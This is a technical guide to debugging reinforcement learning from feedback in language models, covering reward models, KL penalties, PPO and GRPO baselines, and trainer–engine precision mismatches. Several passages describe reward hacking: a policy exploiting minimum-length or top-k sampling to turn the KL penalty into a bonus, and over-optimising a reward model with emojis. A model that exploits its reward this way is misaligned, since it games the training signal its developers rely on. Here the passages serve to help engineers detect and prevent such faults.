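# Debugging reinforcement learning from feedback in language models

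## How reinforcement learning from feedback works and why its faults are hard to find

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on scores for its own outputs. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high scores become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that applies a rule to each answer, such as checking that the result of a calculation is correct. Developers typically apply either kind to a model that has already learned from written examples to follow instructions.

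That earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, is fairly easy to monitor because the dataset stays fixed and the loss (the number that the optimiser minimises) falls as the model gets better at reproducing the examples. Reinforcement learning is harder to monitor because the model generates its own training data, and the loss can rise or stay at zero while the answers improve. When a run fails, the fault could lie in any of a long series of components, so it helps to know what they are and how they connect.

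### One prompt through one training step

The smallest version of the loop in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has two models: the policy, which is the language model being trained, and a reward model, which scores the policy's outputs. A third model, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

*PPO Trainer*, a documentation page for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, shows samples from a run in which a model of about one billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. One prompt (the text the model receives, written x) is a post by someone whose mother woke them with a loud television, and who retaliated by playing "Gangnam Style" at full bass. The prompt ends with "TL;DR:", the usual internet label for a summary.

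In the first step, sampling, the policy generates a completion, written y, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler draws one. The logarithm of the drawn token's probability is its log-probability, and the sum of these over all tokens is the log-probability of the completion. Sampling stops when the sampler draws the end token, often written EOS, or when the completion reaches a token limit. Many trainers sample several completions for the same prompt, and the number of completions is usually called G.

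The next step is post-processing. Code turns tokens back into text, strips padding, and may cut the text at a chosen marker or extract a final answer. Truncation means cutting a completion off before scoring, either at a token limit or at a marker. For the Reddit post, the policy produced a two-sentence summary with an end token, so nothing needed cutting. If the end token had been missing, the run's settings would have subtracted a fixed penalty of 1 from the score, a practice Hugging Face recommends.

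The scorer then assigns a number to the prompt and completion together. A verifier, the kind of scorer that RLVR uses, does this by rule. A simple one in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* searches a completion for a boxed answer, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A reward model has to learn its scores from preference comparisons: pairs of completions to one prompt, of which a person preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The usual pairwise loss is

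$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If both completions get the same score, the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred one scores higher by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13. Only the difference within a pair enters the formula, so the scale has no natural zero. The summary of the television feud scored 6.84, and that number means little until there is another summary of the same post to set beside it.

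Before the score reaches the optimiser, most RLHF code subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give identical probabilities to every completion and grows as they part. Trainers estimate it from the sampled text by adding up, token by token, how much higher the log-probability is under the policy than under the reference model:

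$$R = r(x,y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. Suppose the Reddit summary has a log-probability of −38 under the policy and −46 under the reference model. The KL estimate is the difference, 8, and with β at 0.05 the penalised reward is 6.84 − 0.40 = 6.44. In Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a help page for TRL, the recommended range for the average KL is 0 to 10.

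A reward of 6.44 is good or bad only relative to a baseline, the reward one would expect for this prompt or batch. The advantage is a completion's reward minus the baseline. One simple method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), uses the average reward of the *other* completions to the same prompt as the baseline. If three other summaries of the post earned 5.0, 5.6 and 4.4, the baseline is 5.0 and the advantage is 1.44. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline of this kind reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value.

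The last step is the update. In its plainest form the policy-gradient loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of completion i, which the optimiser treats as a constant. Lowering this loss makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and completions with a negative advantage less likely. The method contains no other notion of quality. If a sign is wrong somewhere upstream, as it was in an OpenAI run in 2019, the optimiser moves the policy just as efficiently toward the worst text.

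Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the text. To correct for this, the trainer multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. RLOO takes the ratio over the whole completion. The trainer also clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, to keep any one completion from moving the policy too far at once. According to Hugging Face, the average ratio should stay around 1.0, and values such as 2.0, 1000 or 0.1 mean that the updates are too drastic. After these steps, the updated policy samples the next batch.

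### How PPO and GRPO set the baseline

The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they arrive at the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant of which trained the original ChatGPT, adds a fourth model, the value function, which learns during the run to predict the reward still to come from each point in a completion. Every token can then have its own advantage, at the price of another large network that may itself be badly trained. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular for reasoning tasks, does without that network. It samples a group of completions to one prompt and computes

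$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

so that every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If two of eight completions to a maths problem are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43: each correct completion has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO in its standard form also adds the KL penalty to the loss directly, where RLOO and PPO subtract it from the reward. Many RLVR runs now leave the KL penalty out altogether, as Lambert notes.

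### Why the faults are hard to find

An error in one part of the loop affects the other parts. For example, if the token limit is slightly too short for a summarisation task, long summaries lose their endings and the reward model gives them low scores. The advantages of short summaries rise, the update makes short summaries more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. A few hundred steps later, the truncation has nearly vanished from the logs because the policy now writes text that fits. An engineer who sees the oddly terse summaries might reasonably suspect that the reward model is biased toward brevity. Unlike in supervised training, where a bad setting leaves the dataset unchanged, the error alters the data for every later step, and each component keeps processing what it receives without a crash or a warning.

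The loss is little help in finding faults. On the first update after sampling, the current policy and the sampling policy are identical, so every probability ratio equals 1 and the clipped loss is minus the average advantage. The advantages within a group sum to zero by construction, so the policy part of the loss is zero however good or bad the completions are, even though its gradient is not. Schemes that give longer completions more weight move the loss away from zero, but this shift is also unrelated to quality. The log-probability form of the loss has the same gradient at that point but a different value.

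The arithmetic of GRPO predicts a near-zero loss for a healthy run with one update per batch, which confuses people in practice. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user's intermediate logs showed a loss of 0.0 while the KL rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006, which suggests that the policy was changing. One reply guessed at a fault in how the library displays small numbers, which may be part of the explanation. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring such runs, treats a GRPO loss that rises, falls or oscillates as potentially fine.

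Hugging Face suggests watching mean reward and KL instead. These are better measures, but mean reward can also mislead. In over-optimisation, the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls, so the run looks like a success on the reward curve alone. The FAQ's example is a policy that fills its text with exclamation marks or emojis because the reward model happens to score them highly.

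Noise also makes faults hard to find. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1 and a policy that is right half the time, the average reward over 64 independent completions varies by about six percentage points (one standard deviation) from sampling alone. That is enough to hide a two-point improvement in the policy. Results also vary between runs, and the practitioner's essay *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes this variance as often too high for strong statistical significance. The essay adds that most code changes do not help, and any of them may introduce a new bug. An engineer who makes ten changes and watches one curve therefore has very little idea which changes mattered.

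Averaging over many runs would fix this, but each run takes a lot of time and compute, and generation is often the main bottleneck. An example configuration for training a reasoning model in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* generates 16 completions per prompt of up to 32,768 tokens each, or more than half a million tokens per prompt in the worst case. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes making a guess in the evening, finding a failed run in the morning, guessing again, and having no solution after a week. Running several guesses in parallel helped only somewhat, since it cost money and left the writer no clearer about what evidence was needed. The writer became more productive after switching to fewer experiments and thinking much more about the possible causes. That advice comes from reinforcement learning in general, but it applies at least as much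 to language models, where one run can occupy a cluster.

The last difficulty is peculiar to optimisation. A bug that creates an easy source of reward becomes something for the training to find. Hugging Face gives a case that involves the KL penalty. If the sampler draws from the policy's true distribution, the KL estimate can be negative for a single completion but not on average, beyond sampling error. Some generation settings break that guarantee. A minimum length, for instance, makes the sampler ignore the end token until the completion has reached a certain number of tokens. The policy can then put almost all of its probability on the end token at those positions, with no effect on the text, because the sampler refuses to draw it. Every token that the sampler does draw now has a tiny probability under the policy and an ordinary one under the reference model, so the KL estimate turns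 sharply negative and the "penalty" becomes a bonus. (The FAQ itself describes the policy as giving the end token a very *low* probability, but by its own formula the trick works only the other way round.)

The bonus can be large. If the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.999 at twenty such positions, where the reference model gives it almost zero, and the two models otherwise agree, each position contributes about −6.9 to the KL estimate. The total is −138, which adds 6.9 to the reward when β is 0.05. This matches the reward model's score for the Reddit summary, without any improvement in the text. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug is often much easier than learning what the reward model rewards.

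### Four causes of failure

A failed run can go wrong in four places, and each calls for a different repair.

The code may not compute what its author intended. An example in *RLOO Trainer*, a page of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, combines two reward functions, one for maths and one for programming. The sample data label the programming prompts "code", but the function that should score them looks for the label "coding". As written, the function returns no score for any prompt in the dataset, an error that checking the formulas would not reveal.

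Even when the code has no bugs, a run can fail because of wrong settings. A learning rate that is too high pushes the probability ratios far from 1. Too large a β keeps the policy too close to the reference model, and too small a β allows it to drift into producing strange text. The minimum-length trick above is another example, because the code works as intended but the combination of settings breaks the KL estimate.

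When the reward is wrong, the code and settings both work, but the policy gets steadily better at something nobody wanted. Wrong code, by contrast, doesn't do what its designers intended. For example, a verifier that crashes on fractions has a bug. If the goal is to teach sound reasoning, the reward is wrong when the verifier works as designed but gives full marks to a correct answer that follows nonsensical reasoning. Reward models are more prone to this problem because nobody writes down their rules and their errors come from the preference data.

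Finally, the task may be too hard for the model. Reinforcement learning can only increase the probability of outputs the policy already sometimes produces. Suppose the policy solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts and GRPO samples 16 completions per prompt. In about 98% of groups, every completion fails and gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide for users of the open-source training framework AReaL, recommends supervised fine-tuning first if the task looks too difficult for the current model.

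All four can produce the same symptom. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, lists three possible explanations in *monitor training* for a reward curve that stays flat or very low: an evaluator that always returns zero or nearly so, completions in a format the evaluator doesn't expect, and a task too hard for the base model. A learning rate close to zero is a fourth possibility. The page's first remedy is to read individual completions and check that at least some earn high rewards, which is sensible. If a correct answer scores zero, the scorer or the post-processing is at fault. If there are no correct answers, the model and the task are the next things to check, though truncation can also leave a batch without a correct answer.

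### The TRL list of debugging advice

Hugging Face's FAQ, in its version of July 2024, offers five pieces of advice for locating such faults:

1. Start from a working example and modify it gradually. Replace the model first, say, and only then the dataset and the reward model, because changing everything at once hides the source of a problem.
2. Develop with small models and scale up later, since a large model can take hours or days to show any improvement. A small model may lack the capacity for a hard task, however.
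3. Begin with a minimal setup. If the reward will eventually combine many signals, optimise one of them first.
4. Read what the model generates. Bugs in the prompt or the post-processing, and settings that cut completions off too early, are hard to spot in the metrics and obvious in the text.
5. Inspect the reward model if the reward does not improve. Score extreme cases, such as plainly positive and plainly negative sentences for a sentiment task, look at the distribution of the dataset, and consider whether the prompt, which the policy cannot change, dominates the score.

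The first item depends on having a trustworthy starting point. A reference run, such as the Reddit summariser, is a published training run with code, settings, logged curves and sample outputs. Practitioners can compare their own curves with it when theirs look odd.

Hugging Face presents the list as tips that its developers find helpful and reports no experiments to support it, so it should not be treated as a tested procedure. A run can pass a check and still be broken. The advice does fit the problem fairly well. Items 1 to 3 limit how many things can be wrong at once, which matters when each guess takes a night to test. Items 4 and 5 have the developer examine completions and scores directly, which can reveal faults that an averaged curve would hide.

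The library has changed a lot since 2024. In June 2026 the front page of its documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, still listed a training FAQ among its guides, but it labeled PPO experimental, and not GRPO or RLOO. The FAQ's generation settings are for PPO. The recommended KL range has probably aged the most, since nothing in particular keeps a run with no KL penalty within it. The five items still apply to GRPO and RLOO, which also have to sample text, post-process it and score it.

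## Starting from a working reference implementation

A reference run helps with debugging only if someone else can repeat it. Repeating it requires the dataset and fixed versions of the code and every library it calls, as well as the settings, curves and sample outputs. Curves from several random seeds also help, because results vary a lot between runs.

Few published examples provide all of this. Hugging Face's *Examples*, an index in the TRL documentation, lists dozens of runnable projects but shows no curves. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* comes closer. Its quick-start script trains a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, takes about a day on eight GPUs, and comes with reward curves. But the curves come from an older model, Qwen2, and Hugging Face expects the newer model's curves to match only qualitatively, so someone whose reward ends slightly below the published curve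 can't tell whether anything is wrong. It is safest to run the script unchanged first and compare later runs with the resulting curves.

The next step is to replace the parts one at a time and compare the training curves after each replacement. A new reward function changes the scale of mean reward, so mean reward can't be compared directly before and after that replacement. Completion length, KL, entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens) and the share of clipped tokens remain useful for comparison, at least over the first few updates.

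It isn't obvious how large a difference between runs should count as a problem. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) defines a "noise floor" as the average KL divergence between models from independent runs of the same configuration, and reports every other model's distance as a multiple of it. A modified run at 1 times the floor differs from the original about as much as a second seed would, while a difference of 30 times the floor is too large to attribute to the seed alone. For everyday debugging, plotting three seeds of the reference run on one chart serves roughly the same purpose.

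### When the last change is not to blame

This procedure assumes that when a working run breaks after one change, that change is at fault. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong when changes interact. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes such a case.

Hugging Face's engineers had just written an asynchronous version of GRPO, in which vLLM, a fast text-generation program, produces completions while a separate trainer updates the weights. To test it, they set the reward to minus the number of tokens in the completion, so the best policy is to stop immediately. Any working algorithm should learn this within a few steps, but theirs did not. The older synchronous trainer also failed under the same settings, so the new asynchronous code was probably not the cause.

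The cause turned out to be a combination of number format and learning rate. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits. BF16 uses 16 and keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it rounds a number by up to about 0.4%. FP16 also uses 16 bits but rounds more finely, at the price of a narrower range. The engineers tried seven combinations on a model with 600 million parameters:

| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Generation engine | Learning rate | Learns the task? |
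|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

Suppose one engineer starts with an FP32 trainer, a BF16 engine and the higher learning rate. This works, but the run breaks when the engineer lowers the learning rate. Another engineer starts with BF16 in both the trainer and the engine and the lower learning rate. This also works, but the run breaks when the engineer switches the trainer to FP32. Both now have the same broken configuration, but the first would blame the learning rate and the second would blame the number format. It is therefore useful to keep the change that broke the run and undo an *earlier* one. If that also repairs the run,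 the two changes interact.

Hugging Face concludes that training fails exactly when the trainer and the engine use different precision and the learning rate is too small to overcome the difference. But the table's all-BF16 run also fails at the lower rate, even though its formats match. The page's own arithmetic suggests a separate cause. A BF16 weight doesn't change when the number added to it is less than 1/256 of the weight's size. The optimiser's steps are about as large as the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.000001 most weights above roughly 0.0003 would never change. If that is right, the failures in the table have two different causes.

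A change can also expose an assumption in older code. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code generated completions of a fixed length, so it could safely read the reward at the last position. If someone switches that code to a dataset with completions of varying length, the last position may hold padding (filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long). The fix then belongs in the original line that reads the reward, even though the most recent change was to the dataset.

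### Tracing a discrepancy to the optimiser

In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt that OpenAI code and carefully debugged their version against it, trying to match its learning curves. OpenAI had used TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library, and the new version used PyTorch. The tasks were to continue a passage with positive sentiment or in a descriptive style.

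The original implementation worked only on eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, which only Amazon's cloud offered, at about $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so the three authors substituted similar datasets and did not run the original entirely unchanged.

They then recorded the prompts, completions and rewards from OpenAI's program, along with its metrics over the first two epochs of training, and compared their own program against that record. Because sampling is random, even two correct programs will generate different completions in the first batch, and their curves will differ from then on. If both programs start from the same weights and use the recorded prompts, completions and rewards, any difference in the metrics has to come from a step after scoring: the advantages, the loss or the optimiser.

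The comparison showed a clear difference:

| Metric after two epochs | OpenAI's original | New code, PyTorch's Adam | New code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Mean probability ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

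PyTorch was making much larger updates from the same data. The average ratio barely moved, so anyone watching only that would have missed the problem, which showed up in the extreme ratios and the KL.

The cause was a small difference in Adam, the optimiser that both programs used. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $m_t$, and of its squared gradient, $v_t$, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A small constant in the denominator, epsilon, prevents division by zero. With learning rate α and decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (which have nothing to do with the KL coefficient β), PyTorch's update at step t is

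$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

and TensorFlow's is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\hat\varepsilon}$$

The formulas differ only in the last term of the denominator. PyTorch multiplies epsilon by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, which, with the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, rises from 0.03 at step 1 to 0.80 at step 1,000 and then approaches 1. If both libraries use the same epsilon, PyTorch's denominator is therefore much smaller early on.

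This matters most for weights with small gradients. If epsilon is 0.00001 in both libraries and a weight's first gradient is also 0.00001, PyTorch moves that weight by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow moves it by about 3% of the learning rate. So copying every setting from the original into the new program would not reproduce the original's behaviour.

The last column of the table makes the diagnosis convincing, because changing only Adam, to a version with TensorFlow's formula, brought every metric close to OpenAI's. This doesn't show that PyTorch's version is worse. Final performance was roughly the same on the smallest model, although the effect grew with model size. A discrepancy with a reference run shows that two programs differ, but someone still has to find out whether the difference does harm.

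Matching the results on the stylistic tasks also didn't guarantee success on other tasks. Hugging Face left summarisation out of the reproduction because a run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 at the quoted price, and because training was brittle. In one run the reward rose, but the policy overfitted and did not show the "smart copier" behaviour that OpenAI had reported.

Replay is easier now because Relax, an open-source training framework, can save generated completions and later load them to run only the trainer. Relax's *Debugging Guide* notes that this gives the trainer identical inputs every time, so an engineer can change the loss or the optimiser and rule out sampling as the cause of any difference.

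### Checks at the first update

Records from another implementation are rare, but you can check some values at the first update without them. Before the first gradient step, the policy has not changed, so every probability ratio should be 1, no token should hit the clipping limits, and the KL from the reference model should be 0.

In an example from the 2023 reproduction, the prompt is "usually" and the completion is ", he would". The three completion tokens have log-probabilities of −3.32, −5.00 and −3.87 under both the policy and the reference model, so each difference is zero. After one gradient step, the policy's values might be −3.65, −5.04 and −3.23. The differences are then −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, which add up to a KL estimate of 0.26. Negative values for single tokens are normal.

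Relax recommends checking that the two sets of log-probabilities are *exactly* equal in the first step. When they differ, it reports that the usual cause is a GPU routine that gives slightly different results each time it runs. An average log-probability of about −0.8 per token may mean that the data doesn't fit the chat template an instruction-tuned model learned, and a far larger magnitude usually means the training configuration is wrong. If the trainer takes one gradient step per batch, the gradient should be small at this point.

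Dropout can also cause unequal values. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same weights give a different log-probability on each pass. OpenAI turned dropout off for policy training.

Padding can have a similar effect if the model processes it as text. OpenAI's code masks padding tokens and adjusts the position numbers so that real tokens keep the positions they would have without padding. The 2023 reproduction did the same, and its raw outputs for the real tokens matched OpenAI's to about three decimal places. A simple test is to score one completion alone and then again inside a padded batch. The log-probabilities should agree to within rounding. The position adjustment belongs only in the scoring code, because the library's generation function already makes it. When the reproduction also passed the position numbers to that function, generation collapsed.

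Some serious faults, such as a wrong temperature, leave the ratios at 1 and the KL at 0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The sampler divides the model's raw scores by it before converting them to probabilities, and the trainer has to do the same. If only two tokens are plausible and their raw scores differ by 2, a sampler at a temperature of 0.7 picks the better one about 95% of the time, but a trainer that skips the division gives it a probability of 88%. If the trainer makes this mistake for both the policy and the reference model, their probabilities still match exactly. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that leaving out the division made the KL rise faster than expected and hurt performance. Comparing the trainer's log-probabilities with the generation engine's would reveal the fault, if the engine reports them after applying the temperature.

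Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a set of slides that accompanies his book, lists other bugs that let a run proceed while it learns the wrong thing. Two concern the mask, the list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count towards the loss. If the mask includes the prompt, some of the training goes into changing the probability of text that the policy never has to write. If it includes padding, the policy trains on filler. Printing a single example with its mask shows whether the ones begin at the first completion token and end at the last. The same printout can show where PPO puts the reward, which should be on the last generated token rather than at the end of the padded sequence.

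Lambert also warns about code that uses old log-probabilities as if they were current. Every ratio then stays near 1, so the first-update check passes despite the bug. Checking the ratios at the second gradient step on the same batch can catch it, because they should have moved by then.

With TRL's default of one update per batch, GRPO divides the policy's probability by a copy of itself and blocks the gradient through the copy. The ratio is 1 by construction, so a ratio of 1 isn't evidence that the code is correct. TRL also leaves out the KL penalty by default, and logs the KL only when β isn't zero. Using these checks in TRL requires turning on a small KL penalty and a second update per batch for a few steps.

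### Sampling settings that turn the KL negative

If the KL estimate starts at zero and then becomes clearly negative, the sampler is the likely cause. The minimum-length setting described earlier can produce this, because the policy can move probability onto an end token that the sampler is not allowed to draw. Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, can cause a similar problem.

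Suppose k is 50, and the reference model puts 95% of its probability on its 50 most likely tokens. The policy could learn to put only 10% on those same tokens and spread the other 90% thinly over the tens of thousands of others in the vocabulary. If the 50 keep their relative proportions, the text doesn't change, because the sampler draws only from those 50. But each sampled token now has about a tenth of the probability it has under the reference model, and contributes ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, to the KL estimate. Over 30 tokens the estimate reaches −68. With β at 0.05, subtracting the KL penalty adds 3.4 to the reward.

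OpenAI's 2019 code avoids the problem by sampling from the full distribution. Hugging Face recommends the same for PPO, with no minimum length, no top-k, and no top-p (a similar filter that keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability). If the KL goes negative under other settings, returning to these is a quick way to test whether the sampling settings are the cause. A KL that stays negative under plain sampling would suggest a different fault, such as a swapped sign or log-probabilities from the wrong model.

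An automatic controller for β can make a negative KL harder to diagnose. In OpenAI's runs, the controller raised β when the KL was above a target of 6 and lowered it when the KL was below. A negative KL is below the target, so the controller keeps reducing β. This slowly shrinks the undeserved bonus, but it also removes the restraint on real drift.

With GRPO, the warning sign is instead an unusually high KL. TRL's version computes KL as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where ρ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, and this can never be negative. In the top-k example, ρ is 9.5, so each token contributes about +6.2 to the KL, and the fault no longer rewards the policy.

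### When the trainer and the generation engine disagree

Even with plain sampling and correct masks, the trainer's log-probabilities may not match those of the program that generated the text. Most current systems generate completions with a fast engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which can change the result of a long sum because computers round after each operation.

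Yao, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that for certain tokens vLLM gave a probability of 1 while FSDP, with the same weights, gave 0. Most tokens differ far less. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured a small average gap in each batch for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the largest gaps were close to 1.0 in log-probability. A gap of 1.0 makes the probability ratio about 2.7, even though the policy hasn't changed.

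To test whether this harms training, the study built VeXact, a generation engine that matches the trainer's probabilities bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. One experiment used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. With vLLM, training improved until step 280, after which the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the reward on a held-out maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534. This is good evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a run, though the experiments cover only maths.

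The same study shows why the usual curves may not reveal the problem. For the denominator of the ratio, a trainer can either recompute the sampling policy's log-probabilities or take them from the engine. Recomputing them makes the ratios exactly 1 at the first update and hides the mismatch, while using the engine's values makes it visible. Both methods failed with GRPO on the smaller model. With recomputed values, the training reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. With the engine's values, it sank to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed at around 0.93. During the first 700 steps of the recomputed run, the KL between the current policy and the recomputed sampling policy stayed almost flat while the reward was already falling.

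Hugging Face's failed test run shows one way the damage occurs. Its engineers split the logarithm of each ratio into a real change in the policy and a gap caused by precision, and measured a typical gap of about 0.08. If the upper clipping limit is 1.2, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient once the log-ratio passes 0.18. A larger-than-usual gap can push the log-ratio past that point before the policy has changed. The engineers call this phantom clipping. It also explains why the learning rate mattered, since larger updates can outweigh the gap.

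*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports a less alarming result. Its system, which gives the trainer and vLLM matching arithmetic, made no meaningful difference to a 35-billion-parameter model's reward over 50 steps. But 50 steps may be too few, since the VeXact comparison took 280 to go wrong. The paper also relays a much faster failure from Fireworks AI, in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A matched run clipped no tokens and remained stable. Since the mismatch can be harmless or make a run fail, an engineer needs to measure it in their own run.

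### Choosing a remedy for the mismatch

One approach is to leave both programs alone and correct the update. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{engine}}(y_t)},\ C\right)$$

The cap C limits the influence of any one token. Yao and colleagues proposed this truncated form in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*. TRL now applies truncated weights by default when it generates text with vLLM.

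Without a cap, a few tokens can dominate the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated from measurements on a mixture-of-experts model that the upper bound on the gradient's error is more than twenty times as large with exact weights as with no correction. Their proposed cap, which tightens when the trainer is confident about a token, had the best average accuracy of the methods they tried on three models. But this correction can introduce its own bug, because for very confident tokens the cap becomes narrower than the rounding in the stored log-probabilities. Without a lower limit to prevent this, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

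Another remedy is a finer number format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the problem to BF16's rounding and recommend FP16. The results in Hugging Face's table are consistent with this, since the FP16 run learned at the low learning rate, but they come from one tiny task.

The most thorough option is to make the arithmetic identical in training and inference. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers audited every GPU operation in the forward pass until vLLM and the trainer produced bitwise identical results. This slows training. In Jiang's matched system, each step took 25% longer.

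Researchers disagree about how far rounding explains the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that shrinking the learning rate suppressed it near step 3,000, and argue that it can't be just static numerical noise. Li and colleagues separate two sources: the engine's rounding, which stayed roughly constant in their runs, and *lag*, which appears when the engine keeps using old weights while the trainer updates its own, and grows with every update. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because Zhang and colleagues' runs had no lag of this kind and Li and colleagues trained for only 40 steps.

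A remedy that works well for rounding can fail badly for lag. Li and colleagues tested a 600-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, where normal training reached 46.5% accuracy. They compared importance sampling with score centring, which subtracts the average push that the engine's probabilities would give the policy at each position. In the rounding case, where the engine used compressed weights, centring reached 46.5% and importance sampling 43.2%, a gap that could be noise on 64 test problems. In the lag case, where the engine used old weights, centring reached 12.2%, importance sampling 20.9%, and the two together 32.0%.

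It makes sense to measure before correcting anything. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for another training framework, describes an option that logs the weights without applying them. Their mean should be close to 1. A second measure, the effective sample size, is the fraction of the data that still contributes after weighting:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}$$

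If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one token has a weight of 20, the mean weight is 1.19, which looks fairly unremarkable, but the normalized effective sample size is only 0.28. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with old weights, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, just as this measure dropped below 0.5.

A more direct test is to let the trainer generate its own completions, which is slow but removes the second engine. If the fault disappears, the mismatch between the two engines is the most likely cause, and a correction or a higher-precision number format is worth trying. If the fault remains, the cause is probably elsewhere. The test may need to run for hundreds of steps, because some mismatches take that long to do harm.

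### Faults in the reference code

A working reference implementation can still have bugs. The 2023 reproduction reports a suspected bug in OpenAI's original code, which gives its eight parallel processes different random seeds but seems to shuffle the dataset with the same seed in each. Bugs like this can go unnoticed because the model still learns, as it did in OpenAI's runs.

Widely used libraries have had more serious problems. In a TRL code review from August 2025, LeonEricsson (2025), in *[GRPO] Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch* pointed out that earlier versions of vLLM couldn't return the log-probabilities they had actually sampled from. A trainer that relied on the reported values could be correcting for the wrong distribution. In the stopping task above, TRL's standard GRPO trainer, which Hugging Face calls "battle-tested", failed alongside the new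 asynchronous code.

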